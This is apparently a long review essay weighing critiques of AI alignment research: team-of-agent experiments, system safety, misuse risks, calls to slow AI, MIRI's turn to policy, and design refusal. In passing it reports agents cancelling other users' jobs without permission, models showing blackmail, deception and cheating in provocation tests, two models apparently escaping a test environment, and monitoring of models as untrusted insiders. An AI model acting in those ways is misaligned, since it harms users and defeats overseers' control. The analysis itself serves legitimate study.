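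Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was an organisational one, in which the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and nearly did so on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. A hospital might make the same reforms, but here an engineer could make them by editing the agents' instructions.

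The experiment has limits. All five models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. The experiment also uses the single agent's choice as the standard of aligned behaviour, so it measures how far a team's priorities shift, but not whether either choice was right.

All of those agents worked for the same customer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete for something scarce. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, programmers trying to get their code accepted before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people ordering food or booking a trip together. The study compared these teams of agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

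The coordinator did better in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result in sharing the computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another. The figures for the programmers were 92% and 81%. At the clinic, the coordinator found a timely appointment for 84% of urgent patients while rebooking the people they displaced, and separate agents did this for 71%. When people ordered or booked together, the coordinator was about twice as likely to honour a particular user's request.

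The causes varied. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message with someone's request.

The remedies differed too. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 group orders, whereas rerunning them fixed 46%. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget but not with the group orders. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. Evidently, part of the problem there was that each agent was too reluctant to displace a routine appointment. That is a fault in how an agent serves its own patient and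 has little to do with conflict between users.

A group can also go wrong because its members are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on the same model responded in much the same way to a shared warning about other drivers, which left the group much worse off. A person might have ignored the warning or tried to outguess everyone who believed it.

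None of this comes close to a catastrophe. Großmann concedes that earlier experiments of this kind did not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, and neither do these. Defenders of alignment can also argue that the first experiment shows an alignment problem. A team of agents that one developer builds for one customer is itself an AI system, so if it neglects what the customer wants, it is misaligned, and researchers can look for ways to align it, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. The agents in *Worse Together* are a better example of Großmann's point. Their users wanted things that could not all happen, and perfect obedience to each user would not have settled who should go first. Somebody has to choose a rule for that, and the choice is political even when only a computing budget is being shared.

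### Dangers outside the model

Engineers in other fields have long seen accidents in which every component worked. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the discipline of system safety, especially the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns against confusing safety with reliability. A single component can be reliable, but safety depends on how the components work together with operators, rules and surroundings. Leveson therefore considers it meaningless to call a piece of software safe without saying where people will use it.

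Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, uses two examples to show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition is more dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority when it is reliable. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is still safe because crews receive new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

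Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by 96 experts, which defined a system as AI models together with components such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the users, and so draws attention away from remedies such as work protocols, training requirements and bans. Selbst and colleagues made a similar complaint about fairness research. Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because its developers cannot know the settings in which people will use it. Where lives are at stake, Dobbe often prefers simpler systems built for one purpose.

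The weather example is less reassuring when the component might work against the people around it. Unlike a bad forecast, a misaligned AI might try to mislead them, and the better it was at this, the less training like the pilot's would protect them. Some developers plan for this possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy of treating a model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on access in case alignment fails. But it is hard to be confident that such defences would hold against an AI much more capable than the people who designed them. Dobbe's argument that a component need not be reliable is therefore weakest for superintelligence, while the argument that reliability is not enough applies to superintelligence as much as to face recognition.

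Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would give to whoever controls it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to modern medicine and to nuclear weapons, and there was no way to get only the medicine. Nielsen fears that nature may also contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. If it does, superintelligence could help people find it much sooner, and could help groups use it such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and killed people with nerve gas.

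An aligned AI might refuse to help such a group. But the refusal protects the world only if every sufficiently capable AI refuses, and Nielsen expects armies, idealists and criminals to build or modify systems that do not. A team including the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on retraining an openly available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety, which takes more than safe matches. By one estimate the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014, and still lost $55 billion. (Nielsen also believes that alignment research hastens dangerous capabilities, which is a separate charge.)

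How far Nielsen is right depends on whether there is a recipe for ruin and whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Aligned AI could help to design vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Nielsen thinks the best reply of this kind is that society will respond to dangers as they appear, but answers that institutions may adapt too slowly. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if the first superintelligence will dominate all its rivals, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen agreed that alignment would matter in that case but maintained that it is a subsidiary goal, which companies have commercial reasons to pursue anyway.

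*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that, unlike Nielsen's, doesn't require anyone to want to do harm. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do in large part because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can do the work better, companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that do not. As people lose wages, they lose influence over what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. Companies can spend their new wealth on shaping laws and opinion, which makes resistance harder. All this could happen while each AI does exactly what its owner asks. It is a forecast, however, and it depends on voters failing to notice or failing to act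 while they still have the power.

### What alignment was supposed to do

Many alignment researchers would accept most of this and find it unsurprising. Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training models on human judgements, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he had written that the field needed a term to separate this problem from others, such as understanding what humans want. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that his rough estimate of 10% for the risk from misalignment left out most of the things that people normally worry about. On this view, alignment is meant to prevent one class of catastrophe and should not be faulted for failing to prevent others.

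Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes may combine in ways that nobody foresees. That is true, but it applies to every precaution and is no reason to neglect a danger that people have already identified. Still, anyone who defends alignment as a way to prevent only one class of catastrophe must accept that solving it would not show that superintelligence is safe to build.

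Alignment may still be necessary even if it is not sufficient. Nielsen concedes in a footnote that safe superintelligence will require aligned superintelligence, and Großmann wants alignment to complement political and institutional measures. Dobbe comes closest to doing without alignment, by advising against general-purpose AI in dangerous settings. For the others, the disagreement is mostly about how much effort society should devote to alignment.

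The best reason to think technical alignment matters a good deal is that even excellent institutions cannot make use of AI that does not do what it is told. A law can require models to refuse to help with biological weapons, but it will achieve little if developers do not know how to train a model that refuses. Shah and colleagues say that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would let regulators impose requirements too vague to write as exact rules. Even the organisational remedy in the sepsis experiment, putting an agent in charge of safety, relied on that agent trying to make the program safe. An agent trying to make the program fail would be an especially bad choice for the job.

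Plans for dealing with the dangers that would remain after alignment is solved also depend on alignment. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists one option, which is to build AI assistants of roughly human ability first and have them work on those dangers. People could trust the results only if the assistants were aligned.

Institutions have one option that doesn't require aligned AI. They can forbid the most dangerous systems, whether or not anyone could control them. But the ban has to hold until alignment is solved, and in the meantime people go without any benefits those systems would have brought.

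Progress on alignment may also increase some dangers, since obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, though some ways of aligning AI need not. They argue that good governance therefore seems essential.

The critics are right that solving alignment would not be enough, but this does not show that governance could replace it. The table shows the main hazard that would remain in each case. Governance counts as adequate here if institutions can decide which AI systems people build and who may use them, and can enforce those decisions. Alignment is not solved today. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour have produced blackmail, deception and cheating.

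| | Governance adequate | Governance inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | Harm that emerges from many AI systems acting together, faster than institutions can respond | People use obedient AI to take power or to kill on a vast scale, or competition gradually deprives most people of influence |
| Alignment not solved | Somebody evades or abandons the restrictions and builds an AI that nobody can control | Companies or countries race to build AI that escapes human control |

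## Do AI alignment researchers really ignore non-technical options?

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can try to make it safe or try to stop anyone from building it. Claim (a) is that alignment research crowds out the second option, along with other restrictions. Katja Grace made a similar complaint from inside the field in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She leads AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

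### Why the field did not try to slow AI

Grace had the impression that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI. They had spent fifteen years trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness and found it extremely hard, yet they thought it was unrealistic to ask other people not to build a dangerous one.

Her colleagues did have reasons. Many expected a slowdown to hold back the most careful companies and countries, so that reckless ones would get to superintelligence first. Others saw no hope of coordinating the whole world when even AI professors were hard to convince. Some feared losing the goodwill of friends at AI companies. Steve Byrnes, for instance, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and Luddites. Some also argued that safety research works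 best on AI that is already close to dangerous, so an early delay would achieve little.

Grace also suspected some less respectable motives. People found it fascinating to work out how to build a mind, hoped to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI, and found it unpleasant to obstruct someone else's project.

She replied that coordination does not require a world treaty, since stigma can spread without one and countries with similar interests may pass similar laws. She also argued that asking AI researchers for caution is not a betrayal, because the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Even a two-year delay would give researchers more time to work and politicians more time to change their minds.

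Grace used simple game theory to answer the argument about reckless rivals. In her version of an ordinary arms race, two sides have 10 units of wealth each, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 units in a catastrophe. The table shows each side's average gain or loss.

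| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever your rival does. If both sides hold back, neither has a reason to start building, so it is worth trying to reach an understanding. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%.

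Grace stressed that these numbers are invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If a catastrophe meant losing 1,000 units, building alone would be a mistake at any risk above about 1%. But the advice for someone whose rival is already building would stay the same, because in the model a second builder adds no danger. So the game supports negotiating with a rival much more than stopping alone.

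In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. Grace found a case in which the best choice was to put everything into safety, even though the rival was racing and AI was only 7% likely to cause doom. Other plausible numbers give the opposite result. She argued that people had treated the arms race as a decisive objection without working through it.

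Her main complaint was that people in AI safety responded to difficulties in alignment with enormous effort but treated difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She wrote that there would be no AI safety community if Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005.

The people Grace describes had thought of slowing AI and could say why they rejected it, so they were not quite in the solutionism trap. But they seem to have given the idea much less thought than it deserved. Grace also warned that she knew only one part of a large community, and acknowledged that some people had studied related ideas under other names, such as coordinating to slow AI at a later stage or steering researchers towards safer projects.

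### Company plans to automate alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a plan to prevent a catastrophe by solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led a new team that was to get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. They intended to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI said that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance, but the plan itself was about research.

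OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and people familiar with the team told a reporter that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. This complicates claim (a), because product development was crowding out alignment at OpenAI.

The idea of automating alignment research outlasted the team. For it to work, AI must become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and people must be able to recognise research that is subtly wrong or dishonest. There must also be enough time to apply the results before somebody builds superintelligence. The time available depends on politics and competition as well as engineering. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help build more capable AI, and a company racing its competitors has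 a strong reason to use it for that.

By 2026 OpenAI was making a similar point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary so that safety and alignment "can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The proposal is non-technical, but one of its purposes is to give technical work time to succeed.

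The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it came after two OpenAI models apparently escaped from a test environment. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories at launch and noted that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

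Many of the signatories lead alignment work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among them Leike, who is now at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Some went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll said that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and should prepare for both.

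It is hard to tell how typical they are. Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people who aren't alignment researchers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many alignment researchers would sign. Some people may also have agreed with the letter but preferred not to sign it.

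The wider AI profession was divided on the pace of progress in late 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences what speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a speed slower than the current one, and about 38% chose a faster one. Most respondents did not work on alignment, and the survey is now three years old.

### An alignment institute that changed its mind

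The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most important counterexample to claim (a), because it helped found alignment research and then largely gave it up. MIRI set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky, one of its founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later spent several years building a community of people concerned about existential risk. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed.

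In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its earlier view had matched Grace's description: it placed more hope in alignment research, despite little progress there, because it thought such an agreement would be so difficult to reach.

MIRI had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, partly because the latest language models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. When its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but considered every other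 plan it knew of even less likely to succeed.

The institute's spending matched its priorities. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, within its usual range since 2019, so it had redirected much of its existing budget rather than adding a small campaign to its research. It had about seven people in communications and a separate governance team, and kept only a small amount of alignment research. Its median forecast for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was now largely about governance.

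MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, although later gifts helped to roughly triple the institute's reserves.

Not everybody welcomed the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought the organization could contribute more through research over the medium to long term, especially technical work that would help regulators set safety standards. A commenter on the announcement objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, far too few to conclude that the problem was hopeless. The commenter worried that the growing push towards policy would draw people away from such work, which is claim (a) in reverse and just as hard to prove.

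### Counting people and papers

Judging by staff numbers, non-technical work seems to have grown faster than technical work. Stephen McAleese estimated that in 2022 the field had about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 people doing non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His 2025 estimates were about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half in three years.

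These figures are rough because McAleese added up estimated staff numbers at AI safety organisations, which is likely to miss academics and people who work alone. Staff counts also don't show how money is divided, since pay and computing costs differ. But if alignment were drawing people away from other work, we would expect the non-technical side to have stayed small.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looks at a different division, between researchers who study the safety of advanced AI and those who study fairness, accountability and present-day harms. Critics of solutionism fit better in the second group. Selbst and colleagues, for example, presented their paper on the five traps at that group's main conference.

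Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. A randomly chosen safety researcher and ethics researcher had a 16.9% chance of being connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the chance was 21.5%.

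Their other main finding is that the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two groups. This is weak evidence that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The figure was 86.4% even with shuffled labels, so most of it comes from the general structure of the network. About half of the authors in the map had published work that used keywords from both fields.

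The study cannot settle whether safety researchers neglect restriction. It measured who writes papers together, and people can read and take seriously work by researchers they never write with. Much of the debate about slowing AI also takes place in essays, policy reports and blog posts, which the study did not include.

The fields may be right to work separately. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things people mean by an aligned AI: one that does its tasks reliably, one that does not make society worse, and one that does not try to take over. These aims can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts should reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which may worry someone who fears a takeover. Jha and colleagues therefore consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the fields premature.

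### Do advocates of a halt still want a technical fix?

Großmann makes a version of the objection that even MIRI has not really abandoned solutionism, because it wants to stop AI only until someone can make it safe. The footnotes to MIRI's 2024 announcement seem to strengthen this objection, because they describe using one technological fix to make another possible. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather use technology to make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

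MIRI replies that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, because of the good that a safe one could do. So it has considered a permanent ban and rejected it, though people can disagree with that judgement.

The proposed halt would also last until problems beyond alignment are solved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes keeping it in place until AI development can proceed without the risk of extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. No alignment method could remove the last two risks by itself. MIRI likewise wants AI to be secure from malicious and careless people before development resumes. It is interested in human enhancement partly because it doubts that regulators could tell when superintelligence had become safe to build and thinks they could judge enhancement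 more easily.

The halt also continues if nobody ever solves alignment. Grace allowed for this in 2022, when she wrote that stopping work until it is safe might mean a permanent end to some systems. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares doubted that security measures or oversight could constrain a self-improving superintelligence, and said that society should deal with the danger "by just not going there".

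These replies answer the charge of solutionism, but not Pi's narrower criticism that AI safety researchers skip the question of whether people want superintelligence. A safety test does not answer that question, and an agreement that ends once the risks are gone would leave it open. A halt would at least give people time to debate it, which they will not have if a company builds superintelligence first.

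### Who still neglects the alternatives?

The charge fits some groups much better than others, and where it did fit in 2022, it fits less well now.

| Group | Until 2022 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teams at AI companies | Fits fairly well | Fits their work better than their opinions |
| Independent technical researchers | Fits in part: many dismissed slowing AI too quickly | Mostly does not fit, though some still prefer research |
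| Governance researchers | Does not fit, but there were few of them | Does not fit |
| Advocates of a halt | Fits MIRI in part, before it changed its mind | Does not fit |

There is less evidence for the earlier period, mainly Grace's recollections and MIRI's account of its own history, but these agree with each other and with McAleese's estimate that technical workers outnumbered the rest by three to one. For the later period, the staff counts and public statements also agree. Independent researchers who still choose alignment almost certainly know about the alternative, and some, like Thiergart, want their research to support regulation.

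Company teams are the hardest to classify because their members may sincerely want a slowdown while their daily work helps their employer release the next model. The theory behind this position, as Fortune (2026) describes it, is that a careful company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely because no rival would behave as responsibly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with part of the warning. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill on a vast scale.

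Alignment researchers at AI companies know that not building is an option, but they lack the authority to choose it. An alignment team can advise against a model or threaten to resign, but the company's leaders decide whether to train it. Those leaders say that competition limits their choices too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among them that AI development may soon have to slow down, and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

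## When have computing researchers argued for not building a technology?

Some computing researchers have treated a decision not to build a technology as a proper result of research, which goes further than an engineer refusing to help a company build it. They developed the idea mostly in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and their early examples were about gardens and grocery lists.

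### Three questions for designers

Studies in this field often end with "implications for design", suggestions for new technology. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) wanted researchers to value a conclusion against building technology just as highly. They proposed three questions for deciding when a technology is inappropriate.

**Would a low-tech or no-tech approach work equally well?** Someone had proposed putting temperature sensors in a garden to show where tomatoes would grow best. Gardeners have made such decisions for hundreds of years without sensors, which need maintenance, eventually break, and may contain toxic chemicals. Baumer and Silberman suggested asking nearby gardeners instead, who would also know about the local soil and rainfall.

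**Would the technology do more harm than the situation it addresses?** Another team designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, but churchgoers thought it might disturb their "inner stillness". Phone apps that encourage people to take the bus are harder to judge, because making, powering and discarding phones also damages the environment.

**Does the technology solve a version of the problem that a computer can handle, and leave the real problem unsolved?** A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car, but it cannot weigh those emissions against pollution from the battery. It also does little to make the user consider a bicycle, or ask why the local roads are unsuitable for one.

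Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves and told their colleagues to keep building. They also wanted researchers to describe the designs they had abandoned and to study what happens when somebody takes a technology away. But they gave no method for weighing the answers to their questions. A gardener, for example, might reasonably think that a better crop is worth the trouble of a few sensors.

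In *Undesigning Technology* (2012), Pierce asked what designers could do about a technology besides leaving it unbuilt. The mildest option is inhibition, which hinders particular uses, as a speed bump hinders fast driving. Displacement removes a technology from a routine, for instance by moving the television out of the living room. Erasure eliminates an existing technology, and foreclosure stops an emerging one from arriving. In this scheme, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is inhibition, while a permanent ban on superintelligence would be foreclosure.

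Pierce also wondered whether doing nothing could count as design. Sandelin and Homewood (2020), in *Design (In)actions*, answered that it can, if the designer makes an informed decision not to act and explains it. These conditions distinguish refusal from neglect.

### Where refusal comes from

In critical computing, refusal means a reasoned decision not to design, build, supply data for or use a technology. The term has a more political history than Baumer and Silberman's questions. Manifest-No's *Why Refusal* traces it to Indigenous feminist thinkers including Audra Simpson, Eve Tuck and Sherene Razack. Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist, wrote about Mohawks who reject Canadian and American citizenship, and she chose not to publish some of what she learned from them. In both cases, the people refusing assert their own authority. A community that withholds its data similarly claims the right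 to decide what happens to that data.

Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to data science in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, which ten scholars drafted after a workshop at the University of Michigan. It pairs ten refusals with ten commitments. For example, they refuse the perpetual use of data about people, and commit to laying data "to rest" when it no longer serves the people it came from. They acknowledge that not everyone can refuse safely. They also commit to entering "ethically compromised spaces", including industry, to change them, so refusal in this sense does not always require people to resign.

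In January 2020, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) organised a plenary discussion, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, at the main conference on fairness in computing, with speakers from universities, Google, Facebook and OpenAI. The organisers pointed out that engineers or students who object to a project typically have no say in whether it goes ahead. They also asked what should happen after a moratorium, and whether anyone can regulate a technology out of existence. That July, in a talk called *What I Won't Build*, the linguist Rachael Tatman (2020) told a workshop on language technology that "should this be built at all" was a more important question than whether a system was equally accurate for different groups.

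Many engineers were still unfamiliar with the idea of refusing to build something. In AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, a student at Olin College describes abandoning a tool that would have collected online data to help identify victims of human trafficking. She says nobody had ever told her that "no" was a valid conclusion.

Organisations sometimes abandon software after complaints. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm that drastically cut the hours of home care some disabled people received. One of them asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment, but this took three years, a court case and a good deal of press attention. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public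 documentation, so their figures don't show that 60% of all such campaigns succeed. Most of the abandoned systems were already in use, so somebody had usually been harmed before the organisation gave the system up.

### Rejecting a whole class of software

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) proposed tests for a whole class of systems, because campaigners who oppose one system at a time may find the same faults in the next. They use the term "predictive optimization" for software that uses machine learning to predict a future event in a person's life, when somebody then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The class includes pretrial risk scores but not a program that chooses which districts the police should patrol, because that program's predictions are not about individuals.

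Wang and colleagues found 47 applications in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and selected eight that were especially consequential. They tested each for seven flaws, which can be put as questions:

- **Does a good prediction lead to a good decision?** A judge may set higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend, but higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
- **Does the software predict what matters?** One medical program predicted the cost of patients' care as a substitute for how much care they needed. Patients with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are.
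- **Do the training data match the place of use?** In some jurisdictions that adopted one pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data.
- **Is the outcome predictable at all?** The health software company Epic said its sepsis predictor scored at least 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An independent study found 0.63.
- **Do statistical adjustments make outcomes fair between groups?** A system can meet a formal definition of fairness and still perpetuate an old inequality.
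- **Can people challenge a decision?** An algorithm in the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and they had no effective way to appeal.
- **What happens when people respond to the system?** A proposal to give kidneys to the patients likely to live longest afterwards would have weakened patients' incentive to look after the kidneys they had.

Wang and colleagues reported concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight applications. They concluded that developers should have to justify any new system of this kind, and should not proceed without satisfactory answers to 27 detailed questions. The standard is stricter when the consequences are severe or people cannot go elsewhere, so it would still allow a travel agency to predict who wants a holiday. The standard also depends on the alternatives, such as a lottery among qualified applicants, or simple categories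 like those the United States used to ration Covid vaccines.

"Against Predictive Optimization" makes a strong case for demanding evidence, but a weaker one for rejecting all predictive optimization. The eight prominent applications it examines may not represent the rest, and some of the evidence comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own reasoning. Judges are flawed too, and bail simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that software could sometimes improve on their decisions. The researchers seem to have softened their language between the 2023 draft, which called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", and the 2024 journal version, whose abstract says it fails "on its own terms".

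All four later wrote a paper with Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) on the gap between predicting an outcome and choosing what to do about it. Narayanan illustrates the gap with two students who are likely to leave college, one because of bad marks and the other to found a company. Extra teaching would help only the first. A college could try to estimate who would benefit from help, an approach that assumes research can reduce at least one of the seven flaws.

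### Facial recognition

Researchers' criticism of facial recognition led to both better software and bans. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The three companies soon released more accurate versions. Some critics, however, objected to the police being able to identify everyone in a crowd, and greater accuracy did not address that objection.

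San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, according to EPIC's *State Facial Recognition Policy*. Oakland and the Massachusetts city of Somerville followed that year. California also suspended the use of facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. The law professor Catherine Crump told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology. She said they normally debated a technology and then adopted it with promises of oversight.

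In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its software, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until there was a federal law on the technology. About 18 cities had bans on police use by the end of the year and five more passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

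The movement then stalled. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Reuters, 2022) attributed the change to rising crime and lobbying by developers. Virginia replaced its ban on local police use after a year, and California let its moratorium expire after an attempt to make it permanent failed, as CPO Magazine reported. But in 2023 Anchorage adopted a near-total ban on government use, which Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* called one of privacy advocates' few recent victories.

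Some bans were also easy to evade. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) described loopholes that differed from city to city, and police in San Francisco and Austin later asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 after its police admitted hiding their use of it from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022). The council relaxed the ban in 2022. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that the police were receiving live alerts from cameras that recognised faces. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the programme is still running, although officials had said it was on hold and it violates even the weaker law.

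The companies' record is mixed too. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely and Microsoft has kept its restriction. But in 2023 IBM agreed to supply the British government with a biometric system that can match faces. Facebook shut down its face recognition in 2021 but brought a version back in 2024 to detect fraudulent advertisements.

There was still no federal law on facial recognition in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025), but 23 states had restricted the mass collection of biometric data. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states, both conservative and liberal, with limits on police use. In Pierce's terms, campaigners aimed for erasure and mostly got inhibition. Those limits would probably have been weaker without the bans, but it is hard to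 be sure. Some cities are still rejecting surveillance technology. Hindmon and Rusch (2026) reported for the radio station KPBS that San Diego's council voted in November 2026 to remove the city's licence-plate cameras after several members changed their minds.

### Asking the three questions about frontier AI

Baumer and Silberman's question about low-tech alternatives works well for a particular use of AI. A clinic, for example, can ask whether a receptionist would book appointments as well as an AI agent would. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to judge, because it trains one model for millions of uses. Only some of these have good substitutes, and many haven't been thought of yet.

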